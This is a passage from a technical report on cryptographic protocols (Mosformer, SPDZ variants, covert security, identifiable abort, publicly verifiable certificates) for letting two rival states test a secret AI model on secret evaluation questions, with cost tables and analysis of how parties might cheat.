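Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a row of numbers and divides the result by the square root of their variance. On a 128-token input, BERT-base computes GELU 4.7 million times and applies softmax to 18,432 rows of 128 numbers.

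Parties that hold only shares of a number have a hard time telling whether it is negative. Suppose that, modulo 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If A's share is 52, the secret is 7 when B holds 55 and −7 when B holds 41. Neither party can tell the sign from its own share, because the sign depends on the sum of both shares. The parties therefore have to compare numbers digit by digit without seeing the digits.

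Mosformer, Cheng and colleagues' maliciously secure system for three servers, turns a comparison into a search for a zero. For each binary digit, the servers subtract the second number's digit from the first's, add 1, and add the number of higher places where the two numbers differ. A zero appears only if the first number is smaller. For 3 and 5, which are 0011 and 0101 in binary, the results are 1, 0, 3 and 3. For 7 and 5, they are 1, 1, 2 and 2.

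Two servers then look for a zero using keys that the third prepared. The keys are shares of a function that is 1 at a single secret point and 0 everywhere else. Neither server learns whether there was a zero or where it was.

For divisions, exponentials and square roots, the servers use lookup tables that work with similar keys. A table of 1/x for every 32-bit number would need 4.3 billion entries, so the servers first move x into a small range. In decimal terms, to find 1/250 they would compare 250 with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, see that it lies between the last two, and divide it by 1,000. The table then needs entries only from 0.1 to 1. The table gives 1/0.25 = 4, and dividing by 1,000 again gives 0.004. The servers do this on shares, so they never learn the range. Mosformer's table for this step has about 4,000 entries.

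Malicious security also adds the most overhead to comparisons. A check on one entry of a matrix product covers all 3,072 multiplications that produce it, but every comparison needs its own keys, and the servers have to check those keys as well as the result. In Privformer, an earlier maliciously secure system for three servers, comparisons took half of the running time on a local network and more than 80 percent over a long distance. Cheng and colleagues timed the comparison protocol that Privformer uses at 5.1 seconds and 442 megabytes for a million comparisons. Mosformer's protocol takes 2.0 seconds and 114 megabytes, or 114 bytes of traffic to find the sign of one four-byte number. An ordinary processor does a million comparisons in about a thousandth of a second.

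Designers can avoid some of this work by replacing GELU and softmax with simpler functions. The MPCFormer system did this and lost more than 5 percent in accuracy, which its users have to recover by retraining the model. This would not suit A and B, because B wants to know what A's actual model can do, and a retrained model with simpler functions may behave differently.

### One system measured both ways

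The overhead of a security model is hard to determine by comparing papers, since research groups use different machines, networks and text lengths. In *SoK*, a survey of private transformer inference, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-ran representative systems under standard settings to make them comparable. Cheng and colleagues tested the overhead of malicious security more directly by measuring Mosformer as designed and then again with the checks against cheating removed.

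The tests ran on three machines, each with a 16-core AMD desktop processor and 128 gigabytes of memory. The local network carried 1 gigabit per second with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds, and the simulated long-distance network carried 400 megabits per second with a delay of 4 milliseconds. The input was 128 tokens for BERT-base and 64 for the base version of GPT-2. In the table, "total" includes preprocessing.

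| Measurement | Online, semi-honest | Online, malicious | Ratio | Total, semi-honest | Total, malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, local | 20.1 s | 59.5 s | 3.0 | 343 s | 607 s | 1.8 |
| BERT-base, long-distance | 49.7 s | 143 s | 2.9 | 877 s | 1,482 s | 1.7 |
| BERT-base, traffic | 1.15 GB | 4.60 GB | 4.0 | 41.6 GB | 72.0 GB | 1.7 |
| GPT-2, local | 9.7 s | 39.3 s | 4.0 | 170 s | 313 s | 1.8 |
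| GPT-2, long-distance | 23.3 s | 98.9 s | 4.3 | 437 s | 771 s | 1.8 |
| GPT-2, traffic | 0.45 GB | 3.07 GB | 6.8 | 20.6 GB | 36.7 GB | 1.8 |

After preprocessing, inference takes three to four times as long with malicious security as with semi-honest security. The whole run takes less than twice as long, because preprocessing makes up at least 90 percent of the total time for BERT and slows down by a smaller factor. On the local network, preprocessing for BERT takes 323 seconds with semi-honest security and 548 seconds with malicious security.

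A company that answers customers' questions cares most about the ratio for the online phase, because that is when customers are waiting. But Huang and colleagues point out that servers can use each key of this kind only once, so a busy service cannot ignore the preprocessing. A and B could finish the preprocessing before the test, but they would still have to send and store all the data, so the smaller ratio describes their total effort better.

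Preprocessing time depends almost entirely on network speed. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the 67 gigabytes that the malicious version exchanges in this phase takes 539 seconds, and Cheng and colleagues measured 548 seconds for preprocessing. On a local network five times as fast, they measured 109. Two states that put their machines in one building could shorten this phase considerably with a faster cable, at least until the processors became the bottleneck.

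Network delay slows the online phase more than preprocessing, because the servers often have to wait for each other during the online phase. When Cheng and colleagues raised the delay on the long-distance network from 4 to 40 milliseconds, the online time for BERT under malicious security rose from 143 to 226 seconds, while the preprocessing time stayed at about 1,340 seconds.

One weakness of the 1.8 ratio is that a malicious protocol without its checks is not the fastest semi-honest protocol. On the faster local network, the maliciously secure Mosformer takes 135 seconds for BERT, including preprocessing. The semi-honest PUMA takes 44 seconds and Ditto, a similar system, takes 31 seconds, and neither has a separate preprocessing phase. Malicious security therefore takes three to four times as long in this comparison. The PUMA and Ditto figures come from those systems' own papers, so differences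 in hardware may account for part of the gap.

Cheng and colleagues also ran BumbleBee, a semi-honest two-party system, on their own machines. For BERT on the slower local network, it took 185 seconds and sent 6.4 gigabytes. They emphasise that the maliciously secure Mosformer beats BumbleBee in the online phase, but over the whole run Mosformer takes more than three times as long and sends eleven times as much data.

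Secure computation can also change the score slightly. To save time, Mosformer computes GELU on 16-bit numbers in steps of 1/64, and uses longer numbers for softmax and the longest for matrix products. Mixing lengths this way reduced the running time on a local network by 30 percent in a test on a simpler transformer. BERT's accuracy on QNLI, a question-answering benchmark, fell from 90.6 percent to 89.1 percent, compared with 90.2 percent when the numbers stayed long throughout. If a treaty set a threshold for the score, A and B would have to agree on the number format beforehand, or A could choose one that pushed its model below the threshold.

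### Without a third server

All of Mosformer's figures are for three servers, of which at most one is assumed to be corrupt. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues described maliciously secure two-party transformer inference as an open challenge. All seven two-party systems they list, including BumbleBee, are semi-honest.

*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presented a maliciously secure framework for large language models. It reports running times up to 18.9 times shorter and traffic up to 103 times smaller than with frameworks such as MP-SPDZ and MD-ML, a 2024 system for machine learning with a dishonest majority. In earlier frameworks, the traffic for functions like GELU grew with the square of the number of parties, while in SMASH it grows linearly. Two states would gain little from that because there are only two parties. They would gain more from the fixed number of rounds in the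 online phase and from more efficient conversions between shares of whole numbers and shares of single bits, which a transformer needs before and after comparisons.

Both factors are best cases, and they apply to a baseline that is already high. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how high. Its protocol, SecureCROWN, is for a situation much like that of A and B. One party has a secret model, the other has secret data, and they want to know whether small changes to an input could change the model's answer. The network tested reads handwritten digits and has fewer than half a million weights.

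Song and colleagues ran the computation in MP-SPDZ twice, once with a semi-honest two-party protocol and once with the maliciously secure SPDZ2k. The online time rose 3.2 times, from 183 to 586 seconds, and the traffic 8.7 times, from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. Even at 10 gigabits per second, sending 10.88 terabytes would take more than two hours, so the traffic figure probably includes preprocessing that the 586 seconds leave out. The computation certifies a neural network, which takes many more matrix products than running it once, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to transformer inference. The ratios are more informative, although this network uses only simple comparisons and divisions and has no softmax.

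Song and colleagues' own semi-honest protocol did the same job in 4.3 seconds with 113 megabytes. It was 43 times faster online than the semi-honest protocol in MP-SPDZ, partly because it relies on a trusted dealer for preprocessing. That gap is much larger than the one between semi-honest and malicious security, so Song and colleagues expect that a specialised malicious protocol could be far more efficient than SPDZ2k in general-purpose software.

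If SMASH's best reduction factors applied to Song and colleagues' test, SPDZ2k's time would fall from 586 seconds to 31 and its traffic from 10.88 terabytes to about 106 gigabytes, which is still more than 900 times the traffic of the specialised semi-honest protocol. This is only an illustration, because the two groups measured different computations.

### When covert security saves anything

Mosformer's figures suggest that covert security could have only slightly less overhead than malicious security. Cheng and colleagues compare 15 systems for private transformer inference, 13 semi-honest and two maliciously secure. None offers covert security, so its overhead has to be estimated.

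Suppose the servers applied cut-and-choose to k copies of Mosformer's semi-honest preprocessing, with a deterrence factor of ε = 1 − 1/k, and kept the online phase maliciously secure, as in covert SPDZ. The totals for one BERT prompt on the 1 Gbps local network would be as follows.

| Preprocessing | ε | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, 2 copies | 0.5 | 706 s | 85 GB |
| Covert, 3 copies | 0.67 | 1,029 s | 126 GB |
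| Covert, 10 copies | 0.9 | 3,292 s | 409 GB |
| Malicious | close to 1 | 607 s | 72 GB |

With three servers, malicious security multiplies the preprocessing by only 1.7. Cut-and-choose needs at least two copies, so covert preprocessing would take longer than malicious preprocessing and still miss half of all attempts to cheat.

Between two parties, covert security can more easily use less traffic than malicious security. If the malicious protocol SPDZ2k sends 8.7 times as much traffic as the semi-honest protocol, up to eight copies of the semi-honest computation would use less traffic than SPDZ2k, which allows a deterrence factor of up to 7/8. A factor of 0.9 needs ten copies, which would use more traffic than SPDZ2k. This estimate favours covert security because it assumes that a single random choice of copies can protect both states. The general compiler by Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin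 has each state secretly check fewer than half of the copies, so eight copies give a factor of only 3/8.

Covert security looks most attractive where a fast semi-honest protocol exists but no equally specialised malicious one does, as with two-party transformer inference in 2025. Ten copies of BumbleBee would use 64 gigabytes of traffic for one BERT prompt, which is less than the maliciously secure Mosformer uses, and would not need Mosformer's third server. But BumbleBee has no separate preprocessing phase, so the parties would have no copies to open before the secrets enter the computation. They would need the compiler with imaginary parties, which multiplies the number of parties as well as the work. If specialised malicious protocols for two parties reach an overhead over semi-honest ones as low as Mosformer's, covert security will lose its advantage here too.

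### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose B's test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each, roughly the 500 characters assumed for the garbled-circuit example, and a model the size of BERT answers each question in one pass. The servers compare each answer with B's secret solution and add up the points, which takes negligible extra work. The table shows the whole run, including preprocessing, on Mosformer's three servers, with questions processed one at a time.

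| Network | Semi-honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Local, 5 gigabits per second | 0.9 days | 1.6 days |
| Local, 1 gigabit per second | 4.0 days | 7.0 days |
| 400 megabits per second, 4 ms delay | 10.2 days | 17.2 days |
| 400 megabits per second, 40 ms delay | 10.7 days | 18.2 days |
| Traffic on any network | 42 TB | 72 TB |

These requirements would not stop two governments. On the slower local network, the malicious online phase takes 16.5 hours, so the engineers could do the preprocessing in the week before and run the test in a day. If they prepared the whole test in advance, the servers would have to store up to 67 terabytes of keys and random numbers. The engineers could also split the questions among 20 sets of machines, each with its own network, which would cut the whole malicious run from seven days to about eight and a half hours without changing the total traffic.

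The covert version with two copies would take 8.2 days on the slower local network and exchange 85 terabytes.

Open-ended questions change the estimate much more than the choice of security model does, because a language model needs another pass for each token it writes. The maliciously secure Mosformer takes 313 seconds for one pass of GPT-2 on the slower local network, so 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take almost two years. Reusing intermediate results from earlier tokens would shorten this, as it does in ordinary inference, but a test on how to make nerve agents would probably need long answers.

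### How far this is from frontier models

States would not need a treaty to test models as small as BERT or the smallest GPT-2, so the costs for larger models matter more. Of the eight cryptographic inference systems in *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for models offered as cloud services, only PUMA and BumbleBee had run a model with at least seven billion weights. SIGMA, which relies on a dealer, has also run LLaMA-2, whose smallest version has seven billion weights. PUMA took about five minutes per token with three semi-honest servers. An ordinary graphics processor produces dozens of tokens per second with a model of that size, so PUMA is roughly ten thousand times slower.

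Companies rarely publish the size of their most capable models. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. If PUMA's time grew in proportion to the number of weights used, a token would take 26 minutes. But the weights DeepSeek-V3 uses depend on the text, so servers that skipped the others would learn something about B's questions. The servers could hide this completely by using all 671 billion weights for each token, which would take eight hours at the same rate.

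These figures are still for semi-honest security. The estimate is crude because the overhead of comparisons depends more on the width of the layers and the length of the text than on the number of weights. Recent models also reason at length before they answer, and at 26 minutes per token, 10,000 tokens would take about half a year. Extra machines would help much less with one long answer than with many separate questions, because each token depends on the ones before it.

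Faster protocols and hardware will reduce these times. Huang and colleagues expect computing speed to improve faster than networks, which would benefit fully homomorphic encryption more than MPC. In fully homomorphic encryption, B would encrypt its questions and A's server would compute on them without exchanging messages until the end. This is slow on today's hardware, and the encrypted data take up tens of gigabytes of a graphics processor's memory even for small models. Encryption alone would not stop A from running a different computation on B's questions.

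For now, enclaves are the fast way to run a secret model on secret questions. A study cited by Zhou and colleagues found that enclave mode on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, slows most language-model queries by less than 7 percent, and larger models by even less. Two states that will not trust the chip's manufacturer would have to accept a computation thousands of times slower, or test a model much smaller than the ones that worry them.

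## Identifiable abort: finding out who broke the protocol

If the MAC check at the end of a SPDZ run fails, the parties know that somebody changed a number, but not who. Suppose a third state, C, joins A and B in the computation. The three hold shares of the value 30 modulo 101, and A's share is 12. When they open the value, A receives 45 from B and 79 from C. The shares add up to 35 modulo 101, so the check fails. From what A has seen, either B or C could have sent a wrong share.

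| Who lied | B's true share | B sent | C's true share | C sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 45 | 79 | 79 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 74 | 79 |

The true shares add up to 30 in both rows, and A has no reason to think one row more likely than the other. The tag does not help because it covers only the total, not the individual shares.

A state can therefore spoil a run without consequences. Spini and Fehr (2016), in *Cheater Detection in SPDZ Multiparty Computation*, suggest that a party may do so because it expects a result it will not like, wants to read the result and keep it from the others, or simply wants to do damage. Repeating the run is almost useless, because the same party can spoil it again. The parties check their numbers only at the end, so one false number in the first minute wastes all the later computation and all the triples. The 1,000-question test on Mosformer's servers took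 a week on the slower local network. A state that wanted such tests to end could spoil one after another while complaining about the failures like everyone else.

### The same name from every honest party

Identifiable abort guarantees that when a protocol aborts, the honest parties agree on the name of a party that caused it. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2014) defines it by changing the ideal model. The attacker can still stop the run, but only by giving the trusted third party the name of a corrupt party, which the third party then sends to every honest party. An attacker who controls several parties must therefore expose one of them each time it stops a run, and it cannot frame an honest party.

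The table compares this with other guarantees that a treaty might ask for.

| Guarantee | What happens if a party cheats | The score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable abort | The run may stop, and the honest parties then name the same culprit | The culprit may have it while the others do not |
| Covert security | The others catch the cheater with probability at least ε | If the cheater escapes, the others may get a false score |
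| Fairness | The run may stop without a name | Either everyone gets it or nobody does |
| Guaranteed output | The run finishes anyway | All honest parties get it |

*Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness* (2024) points out that identifying cheaters does not stop them from learning the result and keeping it from the other parties. If B reads a score of 800 and then withholds its last share, A and C learn that B cheated but do not learn the score.

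A protocol from 1987 already had identifiable abort. Every party proves in zero knowledge that each of its messages follows from its earlier commitments. Proving every message this way is too slow for a neural network, so later work tries to identify cheaters while keeping most of SPDZ's speed.

### Opening commitments after a failure

SPDZ's preprocessing already produces useful evidence, because the parties can keep the ciphertexts of each other's random shares. Each ciphertext works as a commitment, since its owner can later prove what it contains by revealing the random numbers used to encrypt it. The encryption is homomorphic, so the others can also calculate a commitment to any share that the owner should send later. In the example, B's commitment would contain 40, so B could not justify sending 45.

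Checking every share this way would take far too much computation, so in Spini and Fehr's protocol the parties open commitments only after a failure. This may still not identify the cheater, because SPDZ parties usually open values through one of them, the "king player", to save messages. If the total is wrong, the king can claim that B sent 45, while B insists that it sent 40. The commitment proves that 40 was the right number, but only B and the king know which number B sent.

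Spini and Fehr therefore divide the computation into as many blocks as there are parties, and the parties do the following after each block.

1. They combine all the values opened in the block, using random multipliers, and each party broadcasts its share of the combination.
2. If a broadcast share does not match what the king received, the king accuses the sender. If the total does not match what the king announced, the other parties accuse the king. The king and everyone in the dispute go on a list of suspects, and the parties repeat the block with a king who is not on the list.
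3. If nobody accuses anyone, the parties check the tag. If this fails, someone has just broadcast a false share to everyone, and the commitments show who.

With three states, the protocol can repeat a block only once. Suppose B is the only cheater and A is king. B sends A a false share but broadcasts the right one, so A accuses B. C cannot tell whether A or B is lying. C becomes king, and if B does the same to C, all three are suspects and the protocol stops. By then, A and C have each caught B sending a false share. Spini and Fehr prove that no honest party names another honest party as a cheater. Honest parties can therefore disagree about the culprit only if there are at least two honest parties and two cheaters, which requires at least four states.

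If nobody cheats, this takes practically the same time as ordinary SPDZ. With n parties, there are at most n repetitions, each covering one n-th of the computation, so disputes at most double the work. Opening the commitments takes much longer, since the number of cryptographic operations grows with the size of the computation, but it happens only when a party has broadcast a false share. To keep a failed check from revealing α, Spini and Fehr multiply the check value by a random number before opening it. The result shows whether the value was zero and almost nothing else, so the parties can keep using the same key.

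All this covers only the online phase. Baum, Melissaris and colleagues note in *Cheater Identification on a Budget* (2024) that identifying cheaters in the preprocessing too would require resource-intensive additions, such as proofs of correct decryption.

### Rerunning the preprocessing in the open

Since nobody has entered a secret yet, the parties can check a failed preprocessing phase by recomputing each other's messages from their random numbers, as in the compiler for covert security. In the version Ishai and colleagues introduced, each party commits to all its random numbers before the phase begins, and everyone opens these commitments only if the phase fails. Baum and colleagues add a digital signature to every message, so that B cannot deny sending a number and C cannot claim to have received one that B never sent.

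The security proof is harder than the method because the simulator sends the attacker invented messages on behalf of the honest parties and, after a failure, must produce random numbers that explain them. To do this, Ishai and colleagues needed a form of oblivious transfer that stays secure even if the attacker takes over honest parties during the run. Baum and colleagues avoided that requirement by having the simulator run the preprocessing honestly, so it has genuine random numbers to show.

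Once the parties have entered their inputs, opening everything would expose the weights and the questions. Baum and colleagues therefore return to the design that SPDZ replaced, in which each share has a separate tag for every other party. Suppose B holds a key, 9, and a second secret number, 40. If A's share is 12, its tag is 9 × 12 + 40 = 148, or 47 modulo 101. If A sends 17 with the tag 47, B calculates 9 × 17 + 40 = 193, or 92 modulo 101, and knows that A has lied.

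But C does not know B's numbers, so it has only B's word for this. B could also falsely accuse an honest A by claiming that its second number was 41. Ishai and colleagues cite a proof that such disputes cannot be settled with unconditional security using only secrets shared between pairs of parties. Baum and colleagues settle them with cryptography that assumes the attacker has limited computing power. B must reveal the random numbers it used to generate its key. C can then rerun that part of the preprocessing, confirm that B's numbers were 9 and 40, and see that A's signed message does not match them.

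A never has to open its random numbers, so its inputs stay hidden even though A is under suspicion. B reveals its key, but if the accusation is true, that key protected B only against A's false shares. If A claims that something went wrong, the other parties send A their evidence privately, and A publishes only the piece that proves its claim.

An earlier protocol by Baum, Orsini and Scholl (2016) also tagged individual shares, but with more complicated tags. They report that its preprocessing needs at least n times as much computation as that of a protocol that doesn't identify cheaters, and that its broadcasts per multiplication grow with n³. The table compares the newer protocol's online traffic with that of Le Mans, a 2022 relative of SPDZ that stops without identifying the cheater. It counts the numbers all parties together send per multiplication if nobody cheats.

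| Protocol | 2 states | 3 states | 7 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Mans, faster online version | 8 | 12 | 28 |
| Le Mans, lighter preprocessing | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| Baum and colleagues | 4 | 12 | 84 |

Signatures add to this traffic, and preprocessing sends as many extra numbers again as the last row shows. A cheating party can increase the traffic further by forcing the others to broadcast their messages. For three states, the extra traffic needed to identify a cheater is still modest. Storage grows faster with the number of states, since seven states need six tags per share.

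Rivinius (2025), in *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption*, avoids this growth by tagging each share under a single key that nobody knows during the run. After the last multiplication, the parties publish the key and check every share they have sent. This reveals no inputs, since the parties have opened only masked numbers, and a second key protects the score. Regardless of the number of tags, each party publishes three numbers for the check, plus what it needs to open its commitments. A laptop verifies a tag in about 21 nanoseconds. However, the online multiplications appear to take 4.2 times as long as in SPDZ on a local network and 2.35 times as long over a long distance.

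*Multi-Committee MPC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this technique so that traffic per multiplication stays constant as the number of parties grows. The protocol assumes that a fixed fraction of the parties is honest, so it suits large groups better than a few states that trust none of the others.

### Two states and three states

Spini and Fehr remark that two parties need no special mechanism to identify a cheater, because if the run fails, the honest party knows that the other one cheated. A and B could therefore choose the most efficient protocol that withstands cheating, perhaps Li and Song's, without the overhead of identification.

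A third government cannot tell which state spoiled a run, because A and B will accuse each other whichever of them did it. This is a problem for any limit on the number of tests B may conduct. If stopped runs count towards the limit, A can use up B's ten tests by spoiling ten runs. If they don't count, B can stop runs until it gets a score it likes. Any penalty for an unexplained failure that falls on only one state gives the other a reason to cause one, so the penalty would have to hurt both. For example, each state could get the right to an extra inspection of the other's machine.

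With a third party, C, an outsider can identify the cheater by counting accusations only if most of the parties are honest, which A and B cannot assume. If B alone cheats, A and C both name B. If B and C are both corrupt, they can both name A, and an outsider cannot tell the two cases apart. The definition still holds in the second case, because A is the only honest party and its verdict is correct. To know who cheated, an outsider would need evidence that it could check itself.

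Naming the culprit also helps less with recovery here than in most applications. Researchers often suggest excluding the cheater and starting again. A and B can replace C if it only helps with the computation, but excluding A or B ends the test, because the score requires both the weights and the questions. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) warns that restarting can also be insecure. In an auction, a bidder can use what it learned in the failed run to bid differently in the next. Similarly, if C spoils a run on B's behalf after B has read the score, B could pick harder or easier questions for the second attempt.

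Rivinius and colleagues prefer to keep the computation running. They split each secret so that, for instance, any five of seven states can reconstruct it. Two saboteurs then cannot stop the computation, but any five states that collude can read every secret.

### Crashes, cut cables and bugs

Spini and Fehr assume that every message arrives on time, as do Ishai and colleagues, so they too treat silence as cheating. On a real network, a message may fail to arrive because a ship has cut the cable between A and B. In November 2024, a Chinese ship's anchor damaged two data cables in the Baltic Sea, and Swedish accident investigators later reported that they could not determine whether the crew had done it on purpose.

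Wrong numbers can also be accidental. Signatures expose changes made in transit, but not a number that B's processor miscalculated before B signed it. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes compute wrong results without warning. If this happened to B, the commitments would identify B as the party that deviated. That would be formally correct, because these definitions count a party as honest only if its messages follow the protocol. The guarantee that no honest party will be accused therefore does not protect a state with a faulty chip, and no protocol can distinguish a fault from deliberate cheating.

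Software bugs could produce a false verdict even if all the hardware works. If A and B each write their own program, as malicious security allows, they may interpret a line of the specification differently. Each state's rerun would then make the other appear to have deviated. If they share one program, a rerun repeats the bug, and the check may fail even though both states sent only the numbers the program prescribed.

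The states could reduce these risks by putting both machines in one building, where engineers from both sides can test the cable. They could also allow a day or two to repair a fault. A repaired machine could continue from its saved data, as Aumann and Lindell suggest, but it must not use the same triples on different values.

Rehearsals with a public model and public questions would help most. If a rehearsal fails, both states can open all their random numbers, rerun both sides and find the first wrong number and the machine that produced it. Rehearsals would also let the states measure how often honest runs fail. If one in 200 did, the chance of three or more accidental failures in ten real tests would be about one in 70,000. After that many failures, both governments could be fairly sure that someone had spoiled the tests, although outsiders would still not know which government was responsible.

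## Evidence that convinces outsiders: public verifiability and auditable computation

If A catches B using a rigged circuit or a false share, A cannot prove it to anyone else, because its evidence is a log of messages that A could have written itself. Asharov and Orlandi pointed out in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) that this weakens covert security, since outsiders cannot tell a victim from a slanderer and the cheater loses its reputation only with the victim. They had in mind a citizen who catches a powerful company cheating and is not believed. If A accused B, other governments would probably believe whichever state they were allied with.

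### Certificates of cheating

Asharov and Orlandi propose covert security with public verifiability, in which the honest party obtains evidence of cheating that an outsider can check. The protocol comes with two extra programs, Blame and Judgement. Blame turns the honest party's record of the run into a certificate. Judgement takes a certificate as input and outputs either the name of the cheater or "none". Anyone can run Judgement without contacting the parties, but this requires a public register of the keys that verify each party's signatures.

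1. The protocol has covert security with deterrence factor ε in the strong formulation, even though the cheater sees the certificate.
2. Whenever an honest party reports cheating, Judgement names the cheater, except with negligible probability (accountability).
3. No feasible attacker can make a certificate that leads Judgement to name an honest party, except with negligible probability (defamation-freeness).

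The first condition keeps secrets out of the certificate. In the ideal model, an attacker who is caught learns nothing about the other side's input, so the simulator has to produce the certificate without knowing that input. It could not do so if the certificate revealed anything about A's weights.

Asharov and Orlandi also argue that a protocol with certificates can use a lower ε. Let U_h be what an honest run is worth to a party, U_c the value of cheating successfully and U_f the value of being caught. Honesty then pays if

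ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

Suppose an honest run is worth 0 and successful cheating is worth 10. If a cheater who is caught loses 5 when only the victim knows and 90 when everyone does, the probability of detection ε must exceed 2/3 to deter cheating without a certificate, but only 1/10 with one.

Every maliciously secure protocol meets this definition without issuing a certificate. Cheating cannot succeed in such a protocol, so a false message only ends the run, which the definition counts as an abort. If B spoils a SPDZ run, A gets no certificate. To prove to outsiders that B was responsible, A would need a protocol with publicly verifiable identifiable abort.

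### Why signing every message is not enough

Even if both parties sign everything they send, a victim may be unable to prove cheating to outsiders. Asharov and Orlandi describe three ways this can happen. In one, the cheater stops responding when the other party asks to see the rigged copy, which leaves the victim with a suspicion but no signed proof.

The evidence can also expose the victim's input. Suppose A sends its input encrypted under its own key, and B returns an encrypted reply that A finds to be false. To prove this, A would have to publish its key, which B could use to read A's input. A might also be able to frame B by constructing a different key under which an honest reply from B decrypts to nonsense.

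Their solution is signed oblivious transfer, in which the receiver gets the message it chose together with the sender's signature on both the message and the choice. If the signature didn't cover the choice, a cheating sender could offer the same harmless message in every slot. The receiver would notice that it got the wrong message, but the signed record would look correct to a judge.

Asharov and Orlandi used signed transfers in Aumann and Lindell's garbled-circuit protocol and added a few more signatures. Their version is almost as efficient as the original and has the same deterrence factor. Only the state that builds the circuits can be blamed, because the protocol has malicious security against the state that evaluates them. But each of the millions of transfers that B's questions require would need its own public-key operations. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff reduced this computation in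 2015 by deriving large numbers of signed transfers from a small number of ones that use public-key operations.

### A certificate step by step

The 2020 compiler by Damgård and colleagues for protocols without private inputs also produces certificates. Suppose A and B are making Beaver triples in the earlier case of ten copies, of which each state secretly checks four (ε = 0.4).

1. Each state picks a secret seed for every copy, from which it will derive its random numbers. One extra seed determines which four copies it will check and what random numbers it will use in the next step.
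2. By oblivious transfer, A gets B's seeds for the four copies it has chosen, and B gets four of A's.
3. The states exchange the second part of each other's random numbers and run all ten copies.
4. Each state signs the record of the run, including the oblivious transfer in which the other state received its seeds. If a signature is missing or invalid, the run ends.
5. A now works out what B should have sent in the four copies that A can check. If B's messages in copy 7 are wrong, A publishes the signed record, the number 7 and its own extra seed.
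6. If neither state has found an error, each reveals which copies it checked and proves it by quoting a part of the seeds that only a checker could know. The states use the first copy that neither has checked.

A judge first verifies B's signature, then uses A's extra seed to replay A's side of the oblivious transfer and recover B's seed for copy 7. This seed and the signed record determine every message that an honest B would have sent in that copy, and the judge blames B if any message B actually sent differs. The judge doesn't need to check A's messages, because the protocol prescribes B's reply to any message, including a false one.

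A might try to frame B by publishing a false extra seed. Damgård and colleagues rule this out by requiring an oblivious transfer with perfect correctness, so no choice of random numbers can make the same record yield a different result. They say that a 2019 protocol by Hong and colleagues, which produces certificates for garbled circuits from ordinary oblivious transfer, seems to need the same property but does not mention it. They also say the protocol lacks a formal proof that nobody can frame an honest party.

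B must decide whether to sign in step 4 before it knows which copies A can check. If A had asked openly for copy 7, B could have stopped responding. Refusing to sign ends the run before anyone has entered a secret, so B gains nothing by it. If B signs, A gets its evidence whenever copy 7 is one of the four it can check. If A notices a false message during step 3, it must still continue, or it will not get B's signature.

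The certificate does not make A more likely to catch B. B knows which copies it will check itself, so it can rig the first of the others, which the states will then use unless A checks it. This plan succeeds six times out of ten, but in the other four cases A can prove the attempt to any government.

Damgård and colleagues combine this preprocessing with SPDZ's online phase, which makes the whole computation publicly verifiable with the same ε. They estimate that preprocessing with ε = 1/3 is about three times faster than the best maliciously secure preprocessing of the time. The certificates add almost no running time to covert SPDZ, but they cover only the preprocessing. If B reads the score at the end and withholds its last share, A has no certificate to publish.

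### Reaching a higher deterrence factor

The states can raise ε above this protocol's limit of 1/2 by checking more copies and starting again whenever none is left unchecked. If each state checks two of three copies, one is left unchecked only when both pick the same two. This happens one time in three, so achieving ε = 2/3 takes three attempts on average.

*Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) avoids the repetitions with a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can open, but only after a long calculation that extra machines cannot speed up much. In a small maliciously secure computation, the parties randomly choose one copy to stay closed and lock its number and the seeds for all the other copies into the puzzle. They sign the record while the puzzle is still closed, then jointly reveal the puzzle's contents. If one party goes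 silent, the others can still get the evidence by solving the puzzle. All copies but one can be checked, so five copies give ε = 0.8.

The table is based on Faust and colleagues' comparison with the approach of Damgård and colleagues.

| Parties | Copies | ε with a puzzle | ε with separate secret choices, one run | Expected runs for the higher ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 4/10 | 10 |
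| 3 | 10 | 9/10 | 3/10 | 100 |
| 5 | 6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1,296 |

The overhead of making the puzzle is large and doesn't depend on how many triples the states need. Faust and colleagues' formula for a simple version gives about 1.6 trillion logic gates with a 2,048-bit modulus, but they sketch a way to reduce this greatly.

Rival states would also have to generate the puzzle's modulus together in another secure computation, because anyone who knew its prime factors could open the puzzle immediately. And if B had secretly built much faster hardware than A expected, it could open the puzzle before signing, see that A was going to check the rigged copy, and withdraw. A longer puzzle would give a safety margin, and A would have to solve it only if B went silent.

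*Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability for Honest Majority MPC* (Attema, Dunning and colleagues, 2022) avoids the puzzle, but its compiler needs more than two parties and an honest majority, which A and B cannot assume. *Zero-Knowledge Protocols with PVC Security* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of guarantee to zero-knowledge proofs of statements too complicated for existing methods.

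*Honorific Security* (2025) leaves checking to an outside arbiter, who can identify a cheater after the run. Because the parties do not check during the run, its garbled-circuit protocol is up to 2.37 times as fast as the best covertly secure protocol and up to 13.3 times as fast as the best maliciously secure one. Checking afterwards suits a company that can sue for damages better than it suits A, which could not make its weights secret again once they leaked.

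### Auditing the whole computation

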